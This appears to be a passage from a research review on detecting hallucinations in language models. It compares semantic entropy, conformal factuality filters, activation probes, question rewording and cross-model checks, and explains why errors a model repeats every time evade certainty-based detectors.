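The word "confabulation" has since acquired another meaning. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it for a confident error that persists under any rewording or any change to the instructions or sampling settings. If some such change corrects the error, they call it a "semantic illusion". Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

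The two definitions sort errors differently:

| Error | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same false answer on every attempt | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Different false answers, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| False answer on some attempts, right answer on others | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |

A claim that a detector "finds confabulations" could therefore mean that it catches stable errors or that it leaves them out, depending on how the writer defines confabulation.

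### Five answers under five standards

The table compares the standards on five answers. Three come from examples already mentioned, and two come from Farquhar and colleagues. When they asked a model which country's national music is fado, it answered "Portugal" in every sample. When they asked what the protein STARD10 does, it described a different function each time. The table treats all the STARD10 descriptions as false, uses present-day Wikipedia as the named source, and assumes that the mirror superstition appears somewhere in the training text.

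| Answer | True of the world | Supported by Wikipedia | Consistent with training data | Believed by the model | Not arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fado is from Portugal (every sample) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| A broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck (every sample) | No | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| STARD10 has some false function (changes each time) | No | No | No | Probably not | No |
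| Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C (half the samples) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| The latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo (every sample) | No | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |

The verdict on the Tokyo claim depends on the date of the source, since a 2023 Wikipedia snapshot would support the claim. The belief column is mostly guesswork, because samples from one prompt can't show whether a model believes what it says.

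A certainty score can give only the verdicts in the last column. Three of the five are wrong, because the score passes the mirror and Tokyo answers and flags the correct answer about sotorasib. That correct answer is not a confabulation, since a confabulation must be wrong. But semantic entropy is computed for the whole question, so G12C gets the same score as the model's false answers to that question. A certainty score therefore can't show whether an answer is wrong, which even the narrow definition requires.

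Certainty does not in general measure fidelity to the training data, even though the last column matches the training-data column on every answer except G12C. A model can consistently give a false answer that appears nowhere in its training text, as in the experiment where models inferred the birthplaces of invented people from their surnames. And if the training text contains both a myth and its correction, a model might alternate between them. Each answer would then agree with some of the text, but the model's certainty would be low.

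### Claiming less

One coherent response is to claim only that the method finds arbitrary answers. Stable errors don't contradict this claim, because they are not arbitrary. Finding arbitrary answers is also useful, since, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest, a system could decline questions with high semantic entropy, warn the user, or look for evidence before answering.

The drawback is that a low score does not indicate whether an answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues label low-entropy answers "not confabulation", which is accurate by their definition, but a user could easily read it as "correct". The mirror superstition would get the same label. If a system withholds flagged answers and shows users the rest, the narrow claim applies to the withheld answers, not the ones users see.

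Withholding an answer also doesn't supply a better one. Liu and colleagues make this point in reply to researchers who see hallucination mainly as a problem of confidence. They describe an agent that fails to notice the "Submit" button on a web page. If the agent is well calibrated, it may avoid a false statement by reporting that it is unsure how to finish the task, but the task still fails.

Refusals complicate the narrow claim further. When GPT-4 answered questions about obscure people, it often replied that the information was not available. Such replies agree with each other, so their semantic entropy would be low. Farquhar and colleagues therefore set the uncertainty to its maximum when more than half of the answers contained words such as "unknown" or "unclear". This is sensible, but the score no longer measures only agreement.

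Kim and colleagues do not count expressions of uncertainty as hallucinations because, unlike confident errors, answers such as "I don't know" warn the user. When they re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, they found that the detectors flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. A detector could therefore look effective largely by flagging answers that already expressed uncertainty.

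### Treating certainty as evidence

The other coherent response keeps truth as the target and measures how well certainty predicts it. This requires a set of answers that someone has already labelled true or false. *Conformal prediction* is a family of statistical methods that use labelled examples to limit the error rate on new cases, without assumptions about how the model works. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply it to generated text. Their method removes the least certain claims from an answer so that everything left is probably true:

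1. Collect n prompts of the kind the system will face, and generate an answer to each.
2. Split each answer into claims, and have people label each claim as true or false.
3. Give each claim a certainty score. One version draws five more answers and counts how many of them contain the claim.
4. For each answer, find the safe threshold, the lowest cut-off at which removing all lower-scoring claims leaves nothing false.
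5. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
6. Remove every claim in a new answer that scores below this cut-off, and join the remaining claims into a text.

Suppose an answer contains true claims that score 5 and 4, a false claim that scores 2, and a true claim that scores 1. The answer's safe threshold is 3, so the filter removes the false claim but also the true claim that scored 1. If the false claim had scored 5, the safe threshold would be 6, which no claim can reach, so the filter would remove the whole answer.

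Suppose there are 19 labelled answers and α is 20%. The position in step 5 is 20 × 0.8, or 16. If a new prompt comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its answer's safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that this threshold is no higher than the 16th labelled threshold is 16/20, or 80%. Whenever that happens, every claim left in the answer is true.

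This proof doesn't assume that claims with higher certainty are more likely to be true. Even random scores would give the same guarantee, but the cut-off would have to be so high that few claims were kept. A better score keeps more true claims at the same error rate.

Stable errors make the filter less useful but don't break the guarantee. If four of the 19 labelled answers contained a false claim with the top score of 5, the 16th threshold would be 6, and the filter would remove every claim from every new answer.

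Chen and colleagues propose using a similar effect to compare uncertainty measures. In their version, a method outputs a set of candidate answers that must contain the right one at a guaranteed rate. A measure that gives high certainty to false answers needs larger sets to meet that guarantee, so set size shows how well the measure tracks truth, which agreement alone can't show.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets, checking claims by hand with Google. For biographies, removing around half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from 25–30% to about 80%. For questions people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For maths problems, removing about a tenth gave a similar gain.

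Formally, Mohri and Hashimoto count a claim as correct if a chosen reference implies it, and that reference can be as broad as everything Google can find. In their own labels, they counted subjective claims as acceptable and unverifiable ones as errors. The guarantee applies to whatever standard the labels follow, so if the labellers believed the mirror superstition, the filter could keep it and still meet its guarantee.

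### When an average guarantee fails one group

The guarantee is an average over prompts, so it can hold overall while failing badly for some of them. Suppose 90% of prompts are about ordinary topics and 10% are about popular misconceptions. After filtering, 5% of the ordinary answers and 55% of the misconception answers still contain a false claim. The overall rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%

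So a 90% guarantee holds even though people who ask about misconceptions get a false claim more than half the time. A myth that the model repeats in every sample gets the highest possible score, so the cut-off that removes scattered errors leaves it in place. Raising the cut-off would remove lower-scoring true claims before it removed the myth.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the general problem that a method can make more errors than promised in one subgroup and fewer in another, even when its average error rate is exactly as promised.

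*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) tests Mohri and Hashimoto's method, with one cut-off for everyone, on biographies that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for a sample of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. The standard was at most three false claims per biography, because the certainty scores tracked truth so weakly that a stricter limit would have left little text. Biographies of people whose pages had fewer views, who were probably rare in the training data, were less likely to meet this standard. The experiment shows that an average guarantee can fail a group, but it doesn't show that stable errors were the reason, because it grouped people by page views and not by whether the model's errors were stable.

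Cherian and colleagues fix this by letting the cut-off depend on the group, so that the guarantee holds within each one. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) likewise requires the guarantee to hold in every group, including groups that overlap. As a result, the filter has to remove more claims about obscure people, although it can keep more about famous ones.

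A system can also keep more of its text by offering a weaker guarantee of factuality. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee required removing nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. A claim counted as factual if GPT-3.5 Turbo judged that a reference answer supported it, and language models had written some of the reference answers.

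A group guarantee protects users from stable errors only if someone identifies the groups where those errors are common and labels enough answers in each. A developer can specify a group such as "medical misconceptions" in advance, but specifying "questions on which this model is certain and wrong" requires already knowing the right answers. Treating each prompt as its own group doesn't solve this either. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that an exact guarantee for each prompt is impossible with a finite sample without strong assumptions.

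The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones. If people labelled "Tokyo" as correct in 2023 and the correct answer had changed by 2026, the filter could still keep "Tokyo".

### Scoring a narrow claim on all errors

Researchers usually evaluate an uncertainty measure by how well it predicts whether answers are correct, as *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) notes. This suits a method intended to predict truth, but it is a poor match for one intended only to find confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless scored semantic entropy on how well it detected wrong answers of every kind. In their test on biographies, they checked 150 claims by hand, found 45 to be false and counted all 45 as errors the method should detect, although they acknowledged that some might not be confabulations.

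They defend this by arguing that their results are a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the other errors can only lower the score. The argument holds because stable errors are harder to detect than scattered ones.

Mistaken labels are a possible exception. If a judge wrongly marks a correct but varying answer as false, the evaluation counts semantic entropy as having detected an error that doesn't exist. Farquhar and colleagues checked their automatic judge, GPT-4, against human ratings, so the effect is probably small.

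A lower bound still leaves the narrow claim mostly unmeasured, and the claim is hard to test directly. The natural way to decide whether an error is arbitrary is to resample the answer, but the detector computes its score the same way, so it will do well against such labels almost by definition. An independent label would have to vary something the detector keeps fixed, such as the wording of the question.

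Kim and colleagues ask each question in up to 30 rewordings, with several instructions and five sampling settings, and check whether the model ever gets it right. The labels become fairly stable after about ten rewordings. But a single right answer is enough to change the label from "confabulation" to "semantic illusion", because they take that answer as a sign that the model has access to the relevant knowledge.

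A lucky guess can have the same effect. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. The risk is smaller for open-ended questions, where a guess is less likely to be right. Even so, the two main models answered the typical semantic-illusion question correctly in only 17% and 13% of its rewordings.

Scoring a detector on all wrong answers is still worthwhile, because most users want to know how many errors of any kind it will catch. But the resulting AUROC should be described as a measure of how well the score predicts correctness, whatever the method was designed to find.

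Chen and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that the field's evaluations conflate self-consistency with correctness. Taken literally, this is too strong, because researchers compute AUROC from correctness labels, as Chen and colleagues point out when answering another objection. Their criticism of averages is more convincing, since a method with an AUROC of 0.80 can still give high certainty to a particular dangerous falsehood.

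They propose reporting the share of errors that a method catches while flagging fewer than 0.1% of right answers. This requires many labelled answers, since even a set of 1,000 right answers would allow no false alarms. The error rate among unflagged answers, with stable and scattered errors counted separately, is a more direct measure for someone deciding whether to trust those answers.

Kim and colleagues provide some evidence of how common the confusion is. They examined 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in their titles, published at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 23% treated detecting it as a different task from estimating uncertainty. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one said hallucination and uncertainty should be distinguished, but only four said their own work had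 distinguished them.

### What a paper should specify

A paper that uses certainty to detect false answers should state its standard of truth, and Liu and colleagues' questions are a good guide for this. For the Olympics question, the model could answer from memory and be judged against the official record up to a stated date, even where its training text disagrees with that record. The paper should also state its rule for deciding whether an answer matches the reference, because Chen and colleagues show that changing the threshold for a "correct" answer can change which uncertainty method ranks best.

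It should then explain why certainty is expected to track that standard, and for which errors. For example, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes uncertainty as a useful signal of missing facts and unstable reasoning but a weak signal of wrong facts that a model has learned.

The explanation has to cover the particular measure of certainty used, because different measures often disagree. Chen and colleagues applied three measures to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and listed the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty under each. Any two lists shared only 8% to 22% of their questions.

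Finally, the paper needs labels to test the link between certainty and factuality. They should come from the kinds of questions users will ask, and they shouldn't depend on the model's own certainty. Asking the same model whether its answer is true would only compare one measure of certainty with another. Automatic fact-checkers are more independent but also make mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a checker using GPT-4 and Google search had an F1 score of 0.63 at identifying false claims. F1 combines the share of false claims that the checker finds with the share of the claims it flags that are actually false, and a perfect score is 1.

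The labelled set must also include enough answers on which the model is certain, since users will be told to trust those answers. Even if 300 randomly chosen unanimous answers are all right, the error rate among unanimous answers could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

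## Do a model's internal states reveal more than its answers?

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations, which later layers use to choose the next token. If true and false answers leave different patterns in these numbers, a detector might find errors that the model repeats in every sample. Researchers look for such patterns by training small classifiers, called probes, on the activations.

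### How to train a probe

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect many questions with answers, and label each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a trusted source.
2. Run each question and answer through the model and save the activations from one layer, usually at the last token, since only that token's activations can draw on all the text before it.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the labels from the activations alone, without seeing the text.
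4. Test the classifier on new questions, and then on new subjects.

The classifier is often a logistic regression. It learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and turns the activations h into a score:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. With two activations of 2 and 1, weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and b = −1, w·h + b is 1.5 and the score is 82%. A real model such as Qwen2 7B has 3,584 activations per token in each layer, so a probe has enough weights to memorise its training answers. Testing the probe on new questions shows whether it has done so, and testing it on new subjects shows whether it has learned a cue that works for cities, say, but not for animals.

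In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reconstructed an earlier experiment by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. They trained probes on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using true and false statements about subjects such as animals, companies and inventions. When they tested the probes on statements about scientific facts, a subject not in the training set, the best last-layer probe classified 82.6% of them correctly.

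A probe's training labels give it information about truth that resampling lacks, but they cover only the training questions. For a new question, the probe's only input is the activations, which depend on the model and the text. If the mayor in the earlier example lost her election, the probe's score would therefore stay the same, as a certainty score would. A probe can detect a stable error only if the error produces activations similar to those for the false answers in its training set.

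### A large advantage on misconceptions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model TruthfulQA questions, each followed by a correct or incorrect answer from the dataset rather than one the model wrote, and read the activations at the last token.

For comparison, the study also measured semantic entropy across five samples per question, drawn at a temperature of 0.7. It averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. Incorrect answers varied slightly more, but both averages are close to 0, the score for complete agreement, and the AUROC was only 0.58. The study reports AUROCs for the probes of 0.77 to 0.92 in this comparison and 0.80 to 0.97 in its main results.

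Correctness labels seem essential. When Cho and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, the probes failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. With correctness labels, even a very simple rule worked. The researchers reduced the activations to a few dimensions related to the labels, averaged them separately for right and wrong answers, and checked which average a new answer was closer to. On Qwen2 7B, this rule reached an AUROC of 0.78 with 25 labelled answers and 0.91 with 400.

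They also compared the rule with P(True), which asks the model to judge an answer, on four sets of questions:

| Question set | P(True) | Distance to the averages |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Reading the model's activations helped a lot on misconceptions, where P(True) was no better than guessing, although P(True) reached 0.64 in another of the study's tests. On the other three sets, asking the model worked about as well as reading its activations.

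### How far the probes can be trusted

Cho and colleagues never put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets. They also checked whether choosing the best settings had inflated the results, and found almost no difference. A probe given only the length of an answer scored 0.54, so length can't explain the results.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the probe was responding to an answer's style, by adding openings such as "To be precise,". A probe trained on the original answers still scored 0.926 on these versions for new questions. They conclude that the probe isn't just detecting plausible wording, but the test is too weak to show this, because these openings change an answer's style without making it much more or less plausible.

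New subjects were a bigger problem. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the other three sets, possibly because TruthfulQA's wrong answers are mostly popular misconceptions. A probe could do well by learning to mark popular sayings as wrong, which would help little with ordinary science questions. Training on several sets together raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for five models with at least a billion parameters, but three smaller GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56.

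The probes also did much worse on answers the model chose itself. On CommonsenseQA, the probe for Qwen2 7B scored 0.957 on supplied answers but 0.688 on the model's own. Some decline is expected, because the model might never give a supplied wrong answer, while it assigned a high probability to its own wrong answers. The lower score is more relevant to catching errors when the model is in use.

### Confident errors from misleading text

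A false passage in the prompt can also make a model confidently wrong. In an example from *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked Qwen2.5 7B who the US president is. Without any extra text, it gave an outdated answer, Joe Biden. After reading that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it named him instead, with higher logits than before.

For the main experiment, the researchers took questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, two datasets that come with supporting passages. GPT-4.1 mini wrote misleading passages for up to 3,000 of the questions. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 with a correct passage and 15 with a misleading one. The researchers classed a question as mostly right if more than 60% of the answers were correct, and as mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

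Their main uncertainty measure for a token is

uncertainty = 1 / (1 + average of the highest logits)

so higher logits mean less uncertainty. They averaged the lowest values in each answer, which show how confident the model was in the most confident part of the answer.

With misleading passages, the models were often wrong in nearly all 15 samples. On questions where their answers went from mostly right to mostly wrong, uncertainty became more concentrated at low values in all three models, although one might expect it to rise when a passage conflicts with what the model would otherwise have answered. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, showed little change.

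The prompt used with the passages required the models to answer only from the sources provided, so a model that repeated a false passage was following instructions. Its low uncertainty may be due to having a clear text to copy, and is weak evidence of how certain it would be of the same claim in other contexts.

Zhou and colleagues then trained probes on the models' own answers to three other sets of questions, without misleading passages. This table compares the best of three uncertainty scores with the best of four probes, by AUROC:

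| Model | TruthfulQA: uncertainty → probe | TriviaQA: uncertainty → probe | Maths: uncertainty → probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 9B | 0.597 → 0.734 | 0.774 → 0.783 | 0.757 → 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.642 → 0.794 | 0.774 → 0.812 | 0.664 → 0.703 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.598 → 0.733 | 0.806 → 0.818 | 0.791 → 0.834 |

The probes led by about 0.14 on misconceptions but by only 0.01 to 0.04 on ordinary trivia, a pattern similar to the one Cho and colleagues found. Picking the best method in each case slightly favours the probes, because there were more of them. The study reports no probe scores for the questions with misleading passages, so it doesn't show that a probe would detect those errors.

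### False answers that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, whether or not the answer is true. For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". He was born in Honolulu, but text about him often mentions Chicago. The model is recalling a real association that isn't his birthplace, and its activations may look the same as when it recalls a fact.

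To test this, the researchers asked Llama 3 8B to name people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. It got 3,506 answers right and 8,787 wrong. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the later tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A change larger than the average for right answers meant the model was relying heavily on what it associated with the name. They call the 1,406 errors with such a change "associated" and the other 7,381 "unassociated".

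They then tested how well several methods separated each kind of error from right answers:

| Method | AUROC on unassociated errors | AUROC on associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |

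Probes that were excellent on unassociated errors did little better than agreement on associated ones. This is partly because associated errors are defined as those that rely on the name as heavily as right answers do, so a probe on attention to the name was bound to struggle. The probe on the last token is better evidence, because the activations at that token weren't used directly to sort the errors.

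Associated errors, which are hard for probes to detect, were more common for famous people. Among people whose Wikipedia pages had the most views, 14% of the model's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up about three in ten errors. Among people with the fewest views, they made up about one in a hundred errors.

Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to decline to answer, using unassociated errors as examples of when to do so. It then declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously got right, so it treated associated errors much like right answers.

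Associated errors are not all stable, since agreement would not have reached 0.62 unless some varied between samples. Tan and colleagues' probes scored 0.73 to 0.79 for a similar model on errors chosen for being stable. The type of question probably matters too. People have written many corrections of famous myths, so a model may have learned that a particular saying is a myth even if it sometimes repeats it. People have written much less to deny that a particular man was someone's father.

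### Truth, belief or common opinion?

Even an accurate probe may be detecting something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann showed this by rewriting scientific statements as negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." A probe that had classified 82.6% of the original statements correctly got only 40.8% of the negated ones right. A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 17%, so this one apparently responded to it but still misclassified most of the negated statements. Adding the original scientific statements and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score only to 52.6%.

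Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more examples of negation would probably produce better probes. Their deeper objection is that many other properties correlate with truth in any usable training set. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled. Most Westerners believe such statements, scientists accept them, and anyone can check them online. A probe that had learned one of these properties would do as well on the test set as one that had learned truth, and adding more settled statements would not reveal the difference.

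A probe may also detect what the model believes, in the sense of what it internally treats as true when producing text. Some critics argue that a program trained to predict text can't have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans still came to track the truth in some areas because doing so was useful. Researchers need experiments to find out whether models do the same.

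They propose four standards for calling an internal pattern a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly correct on statements that the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it stays consistent when someone negates, combines or rewords the statements.
- **Uniformity:** one way of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing text.

The probes in *The Confidence Manifold* meet some of these standards. They are accurate, and training on several datasets makes them fairly uniform, at least in the larger models. Cho and colleagues did not test negation, but they found some evidence that the model uses the probe's direction when it answers. Adding this direction to Qwen2 7B's activations while it answered 617 new questions lowered its error rate from 56% to 52%, and subtracting the direction raised the rate to 61%. Random directions had almost no effect. The size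 of the effect is uncertain because they judged answers by counting words shared with the reference answers.

Meeting all four standards would show that a probe detects a model's beliefs, but even a perfect belief detector would label a falsehood as true if the model believed it. The detector could still catch cases where a model gives an answer that contradicts its beliefs, or repeats a myth that it internally represents as false.

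*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) describes probes trained on standard true and false statements and then applied to a model's own answers. The probes' scores could be wrong about whether an answer was true, but they helped predict whether the model would take it back. The study suggests that the probes detect the model's "internal belief", which would explain why they work less well on its real errors than on statements that researchers wrote.

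Some evidence also suggests that probes detect more than common opinion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used a probe to separate false statements that people in a past era believed from statements that were false even by that era's standards. This probe's direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe's, so the two were measuring largely different things. But this result concerns past opinion, not present opinion, and according to the paper, its truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

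### Statements that separate the three

The way to tell these explanations apart is to train a probe on ordinary statements, where truth, the model's belief and common opinion coincide, and then test it where they differ. The table gives the score that each kind of probe should assign:

| Statement and model | Truth probe | Belief probe | Common-opinion probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A broken mirror brings bad luck", in a model that rejects the superstition | Low | Low | High |
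| "Bake cakes at 450°F", in a model trained to believe it | Low | High | Low |
| "3691 is prime", in a model that always denies it | High | Low | Low |

Researchers would need many statements of each kind and a way to find out what the model believes without using the probe. They could sample its answers to differently worded questions and check whether it acts on the claim in other tasks, as Slocum and colleagues did with the cake temperature.

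Those implanted facts allow a clean comparison because the original model and the retrained copy can read the same sentence. The sentence is equally false in both cases and public opinion about cakes is the same, so if the probe's score rises in the retrained copy, the probe must be responding to something the model learned. That could be familiarity rather than belief, since the retraining also showed the model the claim thousands of times. A useful control would be to train another copy on documents that mention the claim just as often but say that it is false.

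The prime number case is the hardest to interpret. A high score would mean that the model contained information about the right answer that it never used in its replies. A low score could mean either that the probe detects what the model believes or that the model has no such information. Assembling a large set of such cases also requires checking a model's answers against an outside source to find falsehoods that it repeats.

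## Which outside checks expose a consistently repeated error?

Asking a model the same question again can't expose a falsehood that it repeats every time. An effective check has to use something the original samples lack, such as a new wording, a second model, a document, a calculation or a person's judgement. These checks differ in how much they add, which errors they miss and what they cost.

| Check | Stable errors it can catch | Stable errors it misses | Main cost |
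|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Errors tied to one wording or context | False beliefs the model holds under every wording | More calls to the same model |
| Ask another model | Errors the other model doesn't share | Shared misconceptions | A second model, and false alarms when it is the one that is wrong |
| Look it up | Claims that a good source contradicts | Errors the source shares or doesn't cover | A search and a comparison for each claim |
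| Run a calculation | Wrong arithmetic and logic | Wrong formulas and inputs | Setting up the problem correctly |
| Use labelled falsehoods | Labelled errors and others like them | New kinds of error, and errors the labellers share | Expert time |

### Rewording the question

Some stable errors depend on how a question is worded. Zhang and colleagues, who reported the three false answers about 3691, designed their method, SAC3, to catch these:

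1. Ask the model to write ten rewordings of the question, and drop any that it then judges to have a different meaning.
2. Get an answer to each rewording.
3. Compare each new question and answer, taken together, with the original pair. "No" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "yes" to "Does 3691 have other divisors?", so comparing the answers alone would be misleading.
4. Use the share of pairs that conflict with the original as the suspicion score.

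gpt-3.5-turbo correctly answered "yes" to "Is the number 3691 prime?", "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" and "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?" The first rewording does little more than move the word "number", so a very small change was enough to remove the error.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a larger test with 500 questions about whether a number is prime, pairing half with a true answer and half with a false one. Checking repeated samples gave an AUROC of 0.659, and checking rewordings gave 0.994.

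That result is less impressive than it looks, because every number in the test was prime. A model that knew nothing about the numbers would have scored perfectly by answering "prime" to every rewording. A second test asked whether a given state had ever had a senator who attended a given college, and the right answer was always "no". Rewording raised the AUROC on that test from 0.561 to 0.997. A general habit of saying "yes" can't explain both results, but a different default answer for each type of question could.

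Rewording helped less on more natural questions. The AUROC rose from 0.742 to 0.813 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, and from 0.705 to 0.772 on questions people had typed into Google. Most of the benefit came from the first few rewordings, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using two to four to save money. The models tested date from 2023, and newer ones may respond differently.

Many confident errors persist when the prompt changes. The people who collected Ding's GPT-4.1 answers each wrote their own prompts. The model counted as confidently wrong when at least 80% of its samples agreed and at most 30% were right. This happened for at least one person on 50% of the GPQA science questions, and for everyone who asked on 28%. So more than half of the confident errors appeared under every prompt tried. However, only two or three people asked each question on average, and more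 prompts might have removed some of these errors. A few may also be mistakes in the answer key.

### Questioning the model about one detail

A false claim near the beginning of a long answer can shape everything that follows. A model that has called someone an architect will then describe buildings, because architects' biographies do. Several samples that start with the same mistake will therefore support each other.

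In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) try to break this dependence by questioning the model about each claim separately. Their method samples five long answers, splits them into claims and has the model write up to three questions about each claim. The model answers each question three times in new sessions, without seeing the long answer. It then estimates how far the new answers contradict its original claims.

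In one example, Llama 3.3 70B described Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, as an Irish architect with his own firm, a landmark tower and two awards. All 11 claims in this biography were false, but he was an architect in three of the five samples. When the model was asked for his profession in separate sessions, it answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

Both new answers were wrong, so they revealed the model's uncertainty but not Byrne's real profession. The scoring was also rough, since the model rated "architect" as a 50% contradiction of its claim that he was an Irish architect, although the two agree. Only three of the five samples gave the false profession, so the error was not fully stable.

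Across six models, counting how many samples supported each claim gave an average AUROC of 0.833 for claims in biographies, and this questioning raised it to 0.864. On other topics, the average rose from 0.723 to 0.740. For GPT-4o's biographies, the questioning did no better than an existing method that also compares samples, while using about 47% more tokens.

### Beliefs that survive every wording

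Rewording a question or asking separate questions can't expose a false belief that the model applies everywhere, such as the outdated belief that Ana Ruiz is mayor or the belief about oven temperature that Slocum and colleagues implanted. New prompts provide more information about what the model believes, but can't show whether the belief is true.

Disagreement between a model's answers is more informative than agreement. If a model says in one session that 3691 is prime and in another that it isn't, at least one answer must be false. If it gives the same answer to ten wordings of a question, the answer may still be false because of an error that doesn't depend on those wordings. But disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong. Simhi and colleagues sometimes turned a reliable right answer into a confident wrong one by adding an introduction to the question, so the original answer may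 be the correct one.

### Asking another model

A second model can contradict a stable error if its own training didn't lead it to the same falsehood. The invented model from earlier always answers 700 questions correctly and always gives the same false answer to each of 60 others. Suppose a second model gets 630 of the 700 right. It gets 30 of the other 60 wrong, and on 18 of those it gives the same false answer as the first model.

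Keeping only the answers on which both models agree leaves 630 right answers and 18 stable errors. Accuracy on the settled questions rises from 92.1% to 97.2%, but the check also discards 70 right answers because the second model disagrees with them. If the second model shared all 60 errors, the check would remove only right answers, and accuracy would fall slightly, to 91.3%.

The benefit therefore depends on how often two models that are both wrong give the same answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. HELM had 14,042 questions with four options each, and Hugging Face had 12,032, mostly with ten.

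| Leaderboard | Number of models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share an error. But one model can't expose another's error if both choose the same wrong option, whatever the reason.

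Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or were more accurate. The study's regression for HELM estimated that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong, rising to about 74% if both models' accuracy was one standard deviation above average. So although stronger models make fewer errors, a second strong model is less likely to contradict the errors that remain.

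Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This judge model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared errors as correct. More accurate models were underrated because the judge marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

### How independent are the newest models?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs of responses, each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, that correlation means that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

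The researchers convert such correlations into an effective number of judges. For n judges with an average error correlation ρ,

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the three frontier models, the effective number of independent votes is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The formula measures the statistical information in the votes, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. Ten judges built from five small open models had an effective number of about 3.5 because their errors were less correlated.

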